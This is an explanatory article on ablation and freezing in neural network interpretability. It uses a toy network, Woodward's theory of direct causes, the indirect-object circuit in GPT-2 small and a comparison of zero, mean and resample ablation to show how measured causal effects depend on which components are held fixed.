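# Ablating and freezing parts of a neural network: how the measured cause depends on what is held fixed

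## What ablating and freezing a component means

Ablation is a way of finding out what a part of a trained neural network does. A researcher picks a component, anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, overwrites its output with a value that lacks the information under study, and measures how the network's output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the component's own output on some other input. Often the researcher also freezes other components, holding each at a stored value, usually the one it had before the ablation, so that it cannot react to the change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks compute their answers, rely on these two operations when they claim that some part of a model causes some behaviour. But the effect they measure depends, sometimes heavily, on which components they froze.

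### One ablation, four answers

Suppose a network has an input x, three components A, B and C, and an output Y, with A = x, B = 3A, C = −0.5(A + B) and Y = A + B + C. When x is 1, A is 1, B is 3, C is −2 and Y is 2. If we then set A to zero, how far Y falls depends on whether B and C are recomputed or held at their original values.

| Frozen at its old value | B | C | Y | Fall in Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
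| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| B and C | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are correct. A reaches Y along four paths, and because every equation here is linear, each path contributes the product of the coefficients along it. The direct path contributes 1, the path through B contributes 3, the path through C contributes −0.5, and the path through B and then C contributes 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. These add up to 2, the fall in Y with nothing frozen. Freezing a component removes the contribution of every path that runs through it, so freezing B leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and freezing C leaves 1 + 3 = 4. Freezing both leaves only the direct path, which contributes 1.

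C cancels half of whatever A and B contribute. Freezing C stops it from responding, which makes A's measured effect twice as large as when every component can react. Freezing B instead makes it a quarter as large as when every component can react. A's direct effect also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If they include A, B and C, they freeze both B and C and measure a direct effect of 1. If they leave out C, they freeze only B and report 0.5.

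Path effects add up this neatly only when the equations are linear. In a real network, the effect along one path can depend on the state of the others, so the separate effects need not add up to the total. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with thirty hidden units and deleted the units singly and in pairs. Deleting a pair did more damage than the two single deletions added together. A unit's measured importance therefore depended on whether the other unit in the pair was still there, even though no units were frozen.

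Ablation with nothing frozen is the oldest form of the experiment. In the nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and recorded which abilities they lost, and Paul Broca traced a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe (Verma and Kumar, *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, 2022). In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a unit in an artificial network as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and they removed the least relevant units. LeCun, Denker and Solla took a similar approach to pruning individual weights in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989).

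### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments on language models concern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current ones. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If z(l) is the stream after layer l, then

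z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, a small block of neurons). The MLP works on each position separately. Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another.

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to that one. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, converts these comparisons into an attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors of those positions using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The weighted average is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The attention pattern determines which positions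 the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and Kadem and Zheng point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that this modularity lets a researcher ablate one head while the others keep running.

This is easy to get wrong in code. Software usually joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so each head makes a separate contribution. After the multiplication, however, every channel contains a mix of the heads' contributions, so zeroing the channels that seem to belong to one head removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations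 Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this procedure with the correct one on a copying task, in a model with 144 heads. The effects that the two procedures assigned to the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

After the last layer the network normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took apart, the formula is

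logits = (z(L)/σ) G W,

where z(L) is the final stream, σ is the root mean square of its entries, G is a learned diagonal matrix and W is the unembedding matrix. The awkward term is σ. It depends on the whole stream, so ablating one head also changes the scale at which every other component's output counts. If σ keeps its old value, the logits are a plain sum with one term for everything that was added to the stream.

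The network with A, B and C works like a small residual stream. Y is the sum of the three outputs, and C reads the sum so far and adds a negative multiple of it. McGrath and colleagues found components similar to C in a language model with 7 billion parameters. These were late MLP layers that often lowered the logit of the leading token, and lowered it less when an ablation had removed the attention output that was promoting that token.

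### The network as a causal graph

The same paper treats the network's compute graph as a causal graph. A structural causal model has variables whose values are set from outside, variables whose values are computed within the model, and a function that computes each variable of the second kind from other variables. For a language model, the prompt is set from outside. The network computes the outputs of heads and MLPs, the states of the residual stream and the logits, using functions defined by its code and weights. An arrow runs from one variable to another when the function for the second takes the first as an input. In a model like GPT-2, where the MLP follows the heads, a head in layer 5 has an arrow to the MLP of layer 5 but none to the other heads of that layer. No arrow runs from a later position in the text to an earlier one, because the architecture blocks attention to later tokens.

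An epidemiologist has to estimate such functions from data, usually without observing every variable. Anyone who has a neural network's weights knows the functions exactly, can set any variable and can read off all the others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason. But someone with the weights still has to work out what each variable means and how to group millions of them into units worth talking about. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

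Researchers overwrite activations instead of only reading them because what a component responds to, or what somebody can decode from it, is a poor guide to what it does. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tested whether units that respond selectively to one class of image matter more to the network's performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was −0.428, so the selective units if anything mattered less, mostly in the early layers. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network in which a trained probe reads out information that has no causal role.

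The notation for an intervention comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Writing do(Z = z) means replacing the function that normally computes Z with the constant z. This removes the arrows into Z but keeps the arrows out of it, and everything downstream is recomputed. The rows of the table above are, in order, do(A = 0), do(A = 0, B = 3), do(A = 0, C = −2) and do(A = 0, B = 3, C = −2). In this notation, ablating and freezing are the same operation, differing only in where the value comes from. Freezing a component at its existing value does nothing by itself. For example, do(B = 3) leaves Y at 2 because B was already 3. Freezing B makes a difference only once something upstream of B has changed.

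The values come from runs of the network. The clean run is the computation on the input of interest, with no interventions. A corrupted run is the computation on a contrasting input, which the researcher picks to differ in the respect under study. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that a certain internal location holds the sum of the first two. The clean run on (1, 2, 3) gives 6. In the corrupted run on (4, 5, 6), that location should hold 9. If the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again but overwrites that location with its value from the corrupted run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, and any other output counts against the hypothesis.

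The total effect of a component is the change in the output when a researcher ablates it and leaves everything downstream free to react. For a change of Z from z to z′, an outcome Y and a context u, which for a language model is the prompt, McGrath and colleagues define it as

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

If z is Z's value in the clean run, the second term is the clean output. For A in the small network, the total effect is 0 − 2 = −2, a fall of 2. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance was also a total effect, with the network's error as the outcome. In their experiments, McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output at the last token position with its output on fifteen other prompts, and recorded the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They first subtracted the average logit from every logit, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't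 change the probabilities. The total effect is defined for a single prompt, and averaging it over many prompts can hide the effect of a component that raises the right logit on half of them and lowers it on the rest.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) combines the two operations. It zeroes one attention head while freezing four later heads, already identified as likely carriers of the first head's effect, at their clean-run outputs. The mediated fraction is M = 1 − (drop with the heads frozen)/(drop with nothing frozen), where the drop is a loss in R², a measure of how well predictions fit the data. M should be 1 if the whole effect travels through the frozen heads and 0 if none of it does. On the 20% of the data most dimmed by dust, M was 0.030, against −0.041 for four control heads, so the suspected carriers accounted for almost none of the effect.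 The MLP layers were not frozen and may have carried more.

For the small network, the same formula gives 0.75 for freezing B, −1 for freezing C and 0.5 for freezing both. The value for C is negative because C's reaction normally halves the damage, so freezing C doubles it. M can be interpreted as a share only when the paths do not have opposing effects.

### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

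Many of the arguments about ablation go back to one task and one model, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

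Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". A positive value means that the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference was positive 99.3% of the time and averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name over the wrong one. The right name's average probability was still only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words, which the logit difference ignores.

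The contrasting sentences use the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and nothing marks one as the answer. Values computed on these sentences therefore lack the information the task requires but keep much of the rest, such as that a name belongs in a given place.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced a version of this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

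- **Previous Token Heads** copy information about the first "John" to the position of the word after it.
- **Duplicate Token Heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first one and write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with its position.
- **Induction Heads** produce the same signal by a different route, with the help of what the Previous Token Heads wrote.
- **S-Inhibition Heads**, four of them, move the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
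- **Name Mover Heads**, three of them, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative Name Mover Heads**, two of them, do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- **Backup Name Mover Heads**, eight of them, take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the Name Mover Heads.

All the complications of the small network appear here. An S-Inhibition Head affects the answer by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so freezing the Name Mover Heads would hide much of its effect. The Negative Name Mover Heads, like C, subtract from the answer. A Name Mover Head writes directly to the output, but the fall in the logit difference after its ablation also depends on how the backups respond. Apart from a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads. They left the MLP layers free to respond, so an effect they attribute to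 a head can include what the MLP layers did with its output.

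## Stating the claim: direct cause relative to a set of variables

Suppose a researcher overwrites the output of one head in GPT-2 small, freezes all the other heads, and sees the logit difference fall. If the MLP layers were free to respond, as they were in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the head may have affected the answer entirely through one of them. In that case, a second researcher who also froze the MLPs would find no effect. The results would not conflict, because the two experiments test different claims. Saying only that the head affects the answer "directly" does not specify which claim is meant.

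In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave definitions that make the difference explicit. They concern causation in general, but they fit ablation experiments well.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward's guiding idea is that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples of changing X in the wrong way. In one, an experimenter sets a barometer's dial by hand but chooses the setting by watching the air pressure, so the dial still predicts storms although it doesn't cause them. In the other, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but they recover because of a placebo effect.

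Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions, which McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, quotes in full. A variable I can serve to intervene on X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. At some of its settings, I alone determines X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y along a path that avoids X.

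The drug trial violates the third condition because the act of giving the drug affects recovery in a way that doesn't go through the drug itself. The barometer experiment violates the fourth because the experimenter's choices depend on the air pressure, which causes storms.

Overwriting an activation in a network meets all four conditions almost automatically. The code sets the value, the component's usual inputs no longer affect it, and the change reaches the output only through that component. But if someone treats channels that mix the outputs of several heads as belonging to one head, zeroing them breaks the third condition, because the change also reaches the output through the other heads.

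The conditions contain the word "cause", so Woodward hasn't reduced causation to anything simpler. But none of them refers to whether X causes Y, which is what an experimenter wants to find out.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y. Everything downstream of X is allowed to change, as in an ablation with nothing frozen.

X is a *direct cause* of Y relative to a variable set V if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or its probability distribution) while further interventions hold every other variable in V at some value.

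"Relative to V" means that the experimenter has to hold fixed only the variables in V. Variables outside V can still change in response to the intervention, and any effect that passes through them counts as part of the direct effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each variable held fixed by intervention gets its value from a separate process that disconnects it from its causes, including X. Freezing a component holds it fixed in this way, which is different from selecting the cases in which it happened to have a certain value.

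"At some value" is a deliberately weak requirement. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt illustrates it with a car. Filling the gas tank makes no difference to whether the motor starts when the battery is dead, but it does when the battery is charged. The gas level is a direct cause because it matters at one setting of the battery. Similarly, changing X needs to make a difference to Y for only one pair of X's values.

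So a positive result is more conclusive than a negative one. A single experiment in which Y changes establishes that X is a direct cause relative to V, but if Y does not change, X could still be a direct cause, because Y might have changed with the other variables held at different values. A researcher who freezes every other component at its clean-run value, zeroes a head and sees no change has tried only one of an enormous number of combinations of values. To show that the head is not a direct cause, the researcher would have to rule out all the others, perhaps by pointing out that the architecture has no connection that could carry the effect.

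"Possible" interventions also include ones that nobody can carry out. Woodward counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides though nobody can intervene on it. In a network, a researcher can set activations to any values, including combinations that no prompt would produce. Most components connected to the output will change it at some combination of values and so count as direct causes. The interesting question is usually how much they change it, and at which values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect as the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X, in stated background circumstances. When the equations are not linear, the difference depends on those circumstances, so researchers have to report both.

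In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner shows that Woodward's wording doesn't settle whether X is a direct cause of Y when the other variables can't be held fixed while X changes. Read as a conditional ("if the others were fixed, Y would change"), the definition makes X a direct cause trivially whenever an intervention on X is possible but fixing the others is not. Baumgartner thinks that in 2003 Woodward meant something stronger, that X is a direct cause only if the other variables can be fixed. In a later paper on mental causation, Woodward treats the claim that X is a direct cause as having no clear sense in such a case.

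This comes up in networks when variables overlap. Suppose V contains both a single neuron's activation and the full vector of activations in its layer. No one can change the neuron's activation while holding the vector fixed, so on the 2003 reading the neuron is not a direct cause of the output relative to V. On the later reading, the question of whether it is a direct cause relative to V is badly posed. The later reading seems better, since the neuron fails to qualify only because of how V was chosen.

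Woodward's most general notion is the *contributing cause*. X is a contributing cause of Y relative to V if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while every variable off that chain stays fixed at some value. The second requirement is needed because each variable in a chain can directly cause the next without the first affecting the last through that chain. Suppose a head can move a neuron's input only between −3 and −1, and the neuron outputs zero for every negative input. The head changes the neuron's input, and the neuron's input can change the network's output when it is positive, but the head never changes the output through this neuron.

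### Four direct effects of one component

For the small network with A, B and C, all four answers from the earlier table are direct effects of A on Y, each relative to a different set of variables.

| Variable set | Y in terms of the other variables | Fall in Y when A goes from 1 to 0 and the others stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {A, Y} | Y = 2A | 2 |
| {A, B, Y} | Y = 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5 |
| {A, C, Y} | Y = 4A + C | 4 |
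| {A, B, C, Y} | Y = A + B + C | 1 |

Substituting the equation of each missing variable into the rest gives the equation for a smaller set. Without B, for example, the direct term for A becomes A + 3A = 4A, because the path through B now counts as part of the direct path. C becomes −2A, so the total effect of A is still 4 − 2 = 2. The total effect is 2 for every set in the table because measuring it involves freezing nothing, so the choice of set doesn't affect it.

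Substituting one equation into another preserves all the values but loses information about interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of two equation systems, one obtained from the other by substitution, that have the same solutions and imply the same correlations. They differ only in what they imply when someone intervenes on the middle variable. Likewise, Y = 2A is true of the small network as long as nobody intervenes on B or C, but it is false once someone sets B to 3.

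### When two paths cancel

In the table A is a direct cause of Y relative to every set, and only the size of the effect varies. With a different choice of numbers, the yes-or-no answer varies as well. Woodward's own example has three variables, with

R = bP and Q = aP + cR, where a = −bc.

If b = 2 and c = −3, then a = 6, so R = 2P and Q = 6P − 3R. When P is 1, R is 2 and Q is 6 − 6 = 0, and when P is 0, both R and Q are 0. Whatever value an experimenter gives P, the direct path adds 6P to Q and the path through R subtracts 6P.

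P is not a direct cause of Q relative to {P, Q}, because there are no other variables to hold fixed and no intervention on P changes Q. It is a direct cause relative to {P, Q, R}, because lowering P from 1 to 0 while holding R at 2 lowers Q from 0 to −6. The small network would behave the same way if C subtracted all of A + B instead of half. Ablating A would then have no effect unless C was frozen.

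The equations need not be linear. Eberhardt gives a probabilistic version in which variable a raises the chance of b from about 0.22 to 0.69 and both affect c, but the chance of c is 0.70 whether or not a is present.

Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually rule out exact cancellation by assuming faithfulness, which means that the only statistical independencies in the data are those the graph implies. The argument for this assumption is that exact cancellation requires the coefficients to satisfy an equation, and coefficients drawn at random would satisfy it with probability zero. But many systems' coefficients aren't random. Exercise heats the body and also causes sweating, which cools it, and over time the two effects roughly cancel because evolution has shaped the body to keep its temperature steady. Training shapes a network's coefficients too, though nothing guarantees that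 it will produce cancellation. Exact cancellation would be surprising, but partial cancellation, like C's, is enough to make a total effect misleading.

### Is being a cause relative as well?

Woodward also defines contributing cause relative to V, and he intends it to cover everything that deserves to be called a cause. Michael Strevens objected, in a 2007 review of Woodward's book, that this makes causation itself depend on somebody's choice of description. Whether P causes Q would then depend on whether someone had included R in V.

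In his 2008 reply, Woodward accepted that direct causation is relative to a set of variables, because its purpose is to settle where to draw arrows in a graph, and every graph has some list of variables. But on his account, X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if there is some variable set, known or unknown, relative to which X is a contributing cause of Y. So P causes Q because the set {P, Q, R} exists, even if nobody has heard of R.

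For this to work, adding variables to a set must never turn a cause into a non-cause. Strevens argued the same year that it can, and McCain sets out the argument. Suppose a careless experimenter wants to know whether drinking bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. Salt also damages the heart, so water drinking and heart disease rise together. Strevens claimed that, relative to a small set of variables, the salty food counts as an intervention on water drinking, and water drinking therefore counts as a cause of heart disease. Once the set includes hardening of the arteries, it represents the other path from salt to heart disease, so the salty food no longer counts as an intervention and water drinking no longer counts as a cause.

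McCain answers that the salty food was never a valid intervention. Even if the only variables on the list are salt, water and heart disease, an experimenter could fix how much people drink, vary the salt, and see heart disease change. Salt is therefore a direct cause of heart disease relative to that set, which violates the third condition on interventions. This seems right, provided that salt is on the list. If the list had only water and heart disease, nobody could even state that salt affects heart disease by a path that bypasses water. Someone ablating a network can largely ignore this problem, because the intervention is a line of code and anyone can check which values it overwrites.

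The cancelling case shows a more awkward consequence of Woodward's reply. Relative to {P, Q}, P is not a direct cause of Q. But P is a cause of Q by the unqualified definition, and nothing in {P, Q} lies between them, so P is an unmediated cause of Q. These two notions of an unmediated cause classify P differently, yet they imply the same result for every experiment. Both imply that changing P will leave Q unchanged if only P and Q can be manipulated, and that Q will respond to P if R is also included and held fixed. Woodward himself holds that there is no causal difference without some difference in what one could manipulate, so by his own standard the distinction shouldn't exist. Worse, a person could correctly believe that P causes Q but have no idea how to use P to change Q, because they know nothing about R.

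One could instead define every kind of cause, including contributing causes, relative to a set of variables. Interventions come from outside the system under study, so someone has to decide what the system includes. (The universe as a whole has no outside, so it is unclear what an intervention on it would be.) Once the set is fixed, whether a causal claim is true depends only on how the system works, so two people who choose the same set and disagree cannot both be right.

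For neural networks, it is clearly better to state the claim relative to a set of variables. Under Woodward's unqualified definition, a head causes an output if it has an effect for at least one choice of variables and held values. Almost every head would meet this definition, so the reader would learn almost nothing from a claim that a head is a cause. A claim that includes the variable set can be checked and can turn out false.

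### Arrows from different sets do not combine

Measuring direct causes a few at a time, each relative to a small set of variables, and then combining them into one large graph gives wrong answers. In the small network, A has a direct effect of 2 on Y relative to {A, Y}. It changes B by 3 relative to {A, B}, and each unit of B changes Y by 0.5 relative to {B, Y}. A graph that combines these three findings implies that ablating A lowers Y by 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, but the actual decrease is 2. The graph counts the path through B twice, once as an explicit path and once as part of A's effect on Y, which was measured without B in the set.

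The arrows in a causal graph can be wrong, as well as the numbers on them. For example, the state of a transformer's residual stream after layer 2, taken across all token positions, affects the state after layer 4, which in turn affects the state after layer 6. Relative to the pair {layer 2, layer 6}, the state after layer 2 is a direct cause of the state after layer 6. If this arrow is added to a graph with arrows from layer 2 to layer 4 and from layer 4 to layer 6, the graph implies that changing the state after layer 2 could change the state after layer 6 even when the state after layer 4 is frozen. It can't, because the network computes everything after layer 4 from that state. Each arrow is correct relative to its own pair of variables, but the combined graph isn't correct relative to any set of variables.

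Reserving the word "direct" for cases in which nothing lies between cause and effect, on any list of variables, would avoid this problem but would also exclude most of what anyone knows about causes. All three arrows would be removed, since layers 3 and 5 come in between, and so would the combined graph. Claims in biology or economics always skip intermediate steps, so all of them would be false as claims about direct causes. If a process is continuous, there may not even be a finest level of detail to appeal to.

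A network has a finest level of detail, more or less, because it performs a finite number of arithmetic operations. But at that level the direct causes of a logit are the few numbers that go into the final addition, and no head or layer is among them. Even these numbers depend on the software, because two programs can add the same terms in a different order and so produce different intermediate sums.

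### Causes that only a softer intervention detects

Woodward's interventions are surgical, meaning they cut X off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes X but lets those causes still affect it. Eberhardt gives the example of adding $5,000 to everybody's income instead of setting every income to a fixed amount. In a network, overwriting a head's output is surgical, and adding a vector to it is soft.

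Eberhardt constructs a case in which a soft intervention detects an arrow that no surgical one can. The variables x, y and z are each 0 or 1. x affects y and y affects z, and the question is whether x also affects z directly. An unobserved variable u affects x and z, and another, v, affects y and z. In a model with an arrow from x to z, when x, y and u are all 1, the chance that z is 1 is 0.65 if v is 1 and 0.9 if v is 0. Since v is 1 in 40% of cases, the average chance is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 when x is 0 and in a second model with no arrow from x to z. The two models are otherwise identical. Neither passively observing x, y and z nor randomizing any one or two of them can distinguish the models.

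Now somebody changes y slightly, so that its chance of being 1 when x and v are both 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Among the cases where x and y are both 1, slightly more now have v = 1. As a result, with these parameters, the average falls from 0.8 to about 0.798 if the arrow exists and stays at 0.8 if it doesn't. Detecting this difference would take roughly a hundred thousand cases, but Eberhardt also has versions in which the hidden effect is as large as possible, the difference between 0 and 1.

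A defender of Woodward's definition can insist that x is not a direct cause of z relative to {x, y, z}, but then has to explain how an experimenter demonstrated the arrow from x to z. The defender can instead widen the definition to admit soft interventions, but these are hard to specify without already knowing the causal structure. In this example, nudging y's chance of being 1 when v is 1 and x is 0 reveals nothing.

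The puzzle depends on averaging over u and v. If an experimenter can also fix u and v at 1, the effect appears as a drop from 0.8 to 0.65 when x changes from 0 to 1 with y held at 1. In a single run of a network on a single prompt, a researcher can fix every variable, so surgical interventions don't hide effects in this way. The averaging returns when a researcher reports a mean over many prompts, because unlisted properties of the prompts then have the same role as v.

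Eberhardt also points out that if one group studies x, y and z while another studies u, x and z, the first will report no direct effect of x on z and the second will report one. Both reports are correct, and there is no settled method for merging them. Two teams that freeze different parts of the same model can have the same problem, though they can rerun each other's experiments.

### Layered and unrolled graphs of a transformer

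Anyone who draws a transformer's causal graph can choose whether to include the states of the residual stream as variables. If they are included, each head reads one state and contributes to the next, and the logits depend only on the final state. Relative to this set of variables, a head in layer 2 of GPT-2 small has no direct effect on the logits, because freezing the stream after layer 3 at all positions blocks the head's entire effect. Unlike some null results, this one holds whatever values the stream is frozen at, since every path from the head to the logits passes through the stream.

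The other option is to replace the states with the sum. The logits then depend separately on the token embedding and on the output of every head and every MLP layer. Relative to this unrolled set, the head in layer 2 can directly affect the logits, the MLP in its own layer, and every component in layers 3 to 12.

We can compare the two graphs by counting their arrows, with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, over all token positions, as one variable. In the layered graph, the stream also has a state at the start, one after each layer's heads and one after each MLP. This graph has 337 arrows, and only one leads to the logits. The unrolled graph has 11,611 arrows, and 157 of them lead to the logits, one from each component and one from the embedding.

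Splitting the variables by position removes some of these arrows. The logits for the next word depend only on the residual stream at the last position. In the indirect object task, the S-Inhibition Heads write at the last position, so they have an arrow to the logits in the unrolled graph. The Duplicate Token Heads write at the second "John", several words earlier, so they have no such arrow. In both graphs, their signal has to pass through later heads to reach the logits.

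The two graphs give the same total effects but differ in which effects are direct. Researchers who speak of a head's direct effect on the output generally mean its effect relative to the unrolled set, with or without the MLPs, because relative to the layered set every head's direct effect is zero. They also have to decide whether to treat the scale factor σ as a variable. If they do, a head's influence on the output through σ is indirect, and otherwise it is part of the direct effect.

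### Does the computation graph settle the choice?

A network's code lists every quantity the network computes and the function that computes it. Perhaps those quantities are the right set of variables, and there is no choice to make.

This has some merit. No hidden common causes lie outside the list. The network has a clear boundary, with the prompt and the researcher outside it, so there is no doubt about what counts as an intervention. Heads and MLP layers are also more than convenient groupings, because each has its own weights and a researcher can replace one without altering the function that any other computes. The unrolled set follows the principle of keeping the parts that do nonlinear processing as variables and leaving out the states that are only sums.

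The residual stream's states are also suitable variables, even though each is a sum and some sums make bad variables. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a bad one. It combines a harmful kind of cholesterol with a protective kind, so lowering the total could help or hurt depending on which kind fell. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that this makes total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause in a study of health effects. The residual stream doesn't have this defect because later components read only the sum. Once a researcher has set it, the mixture of head outputs that would have produced it makes no difference. The components' outputs also pass this test, and the code contains, or at least implies, both kinds of variable.

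The main difficulty with appealing to the code is that it contains many functions and values but doesn't mark which of them are the variables. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers, Wang and colleagues used heads, and others use single neurons. Some useful variables are not in the program as written. For example, the usual software never stores a head's separate contribution to the residual stream. Treating everything in the program as a variable, down to each addition, leads back to the finest grain, where no head is a direct cause of any logit.

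The computation graph removes nearly every source of uncertainty except the choice of variables, which has to come from the question. Once a researcher has named the variables and the values at which to hold them, the direct effect on a given prompt is a definite number that anyone with the weights can compute. To test whether a Name Mover Head's output affects the logits directly through the unembedding matrix, a researcher must include the MLP layers in the set and freeze them. If the question is whether the head's effect has to pass through other heads, the MLPs can be left out. The claim should then be that the head affects the logit difference directly, relative to the 144 heads and the logits.

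## Choosing what replaces the ablated component

After naming the variables and choosing which to freeze, a researcher still has to decide what value will replace the ablated component's output. Ablating a head, for example, means replacing its output with another value, so the measured effect is always the effect of swapping the clean value for that particular substitute.

Let A(x) be the component's output on input x, and let M(x; A = a) be the network's output on x after do(A = a). X′ stands for another input, drawn from a reference set that the researcher picks. Four replacements are common:

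| Method | Ablated output | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | M(x; A = 0) | What does the network do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | M(x; A = E[A(X′)]) | What depends on how the component's output varies between inputs? |
| Resample | M(x; A = A(X′)), with the effects averaged over draws of X′ | What happens if the component responds to a different input? |
| Optimal | M(x; A = a*), where a* is the constant with the lowest average loss | How well could the network do without this component's information? |

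### A large constant and a small signal

Suppose a head writes a single number, h = 10 + s. The signal s is +1 on prompts whose answer is "Mary" and −1 on prompts whose answer is "John", and the two kinds are equally common. The rest of the network turns h into a logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") of 2(h − 10). This is 2 or −2, so the right name gets a probability of 88%. The 10 carries no information about the answer, but later components subtract it, so their output is wrong if it is missing.

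The loss in the next table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated network's probabilities are from the intact network's. It is 0 if the two are identical.

| Replacement | h | "Mary" minus "John" | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 11 or 9 | 2 or −2 | 0 |
| zero | 0 | −20 | 9.63 |
| mean | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| resample | 11 or 9 at random | 2 or −2 at random | 0.76 |
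| optimal | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |

Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal, and the network then answers "John" with near certainty on every prompt. This makes the head look vital, and it would look almost as vital if it had no signal. If h were always 10, zero ablation would still increase the loss by 9.31.

Mean ablation removes only the signal and leaves the two names equally likely, as if the information were missing. Resample ablation also keeps the constant, but half of the time the substitute comes from a prompt with the other answer, and the network then favors the wrong name as strongly as it normally favors the right one. The logit difference averages 0 under both methods, yet resampling raises the loss more than twice as much. McGrath and colleagues explain that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different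 activations. The two agree only when the effect is linear in the activation.

### What goes wrong with zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation takes the least computation because it needs no other inputs. But zero is an arbitrary value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Similarly, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that zeroing a single direction in an activation vector can raise the loss a lot, even if setting it to a typical nonzero constant would do no harm. Zeroing a large output also shrinks the residual stream, which affects the final normalization. Zero ablation can also understate the damage. When it covers everything outside a proposed circuit, it also removes the components that oppose the answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that 33% of predictions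 survived this kind of ablation when it used zeros, but only 3% when it used resampling.

Mean ablation requires running the network over a reference set once and storing the averages. The choice of this set is part of the causal claim. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant. Averaging over Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences therefore deletes the names but keeps the grammar. Averaging over ordinary web text would also delete much of the grammar, so we could learn little about names from a large effect.

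The mean can also be a value that the component never produces. The head above writes either 9 or 11, so its mean is 10, which it never writes. This is harmless as long as the later computation is linear. But suppose a later neuron fires only when h is between 9.5 and 10.5, and pushes up an irrelevant word. Mean ablation sets h to 10 and so activates this neuron on every prompt, although no prompt activates it in the unablated model.

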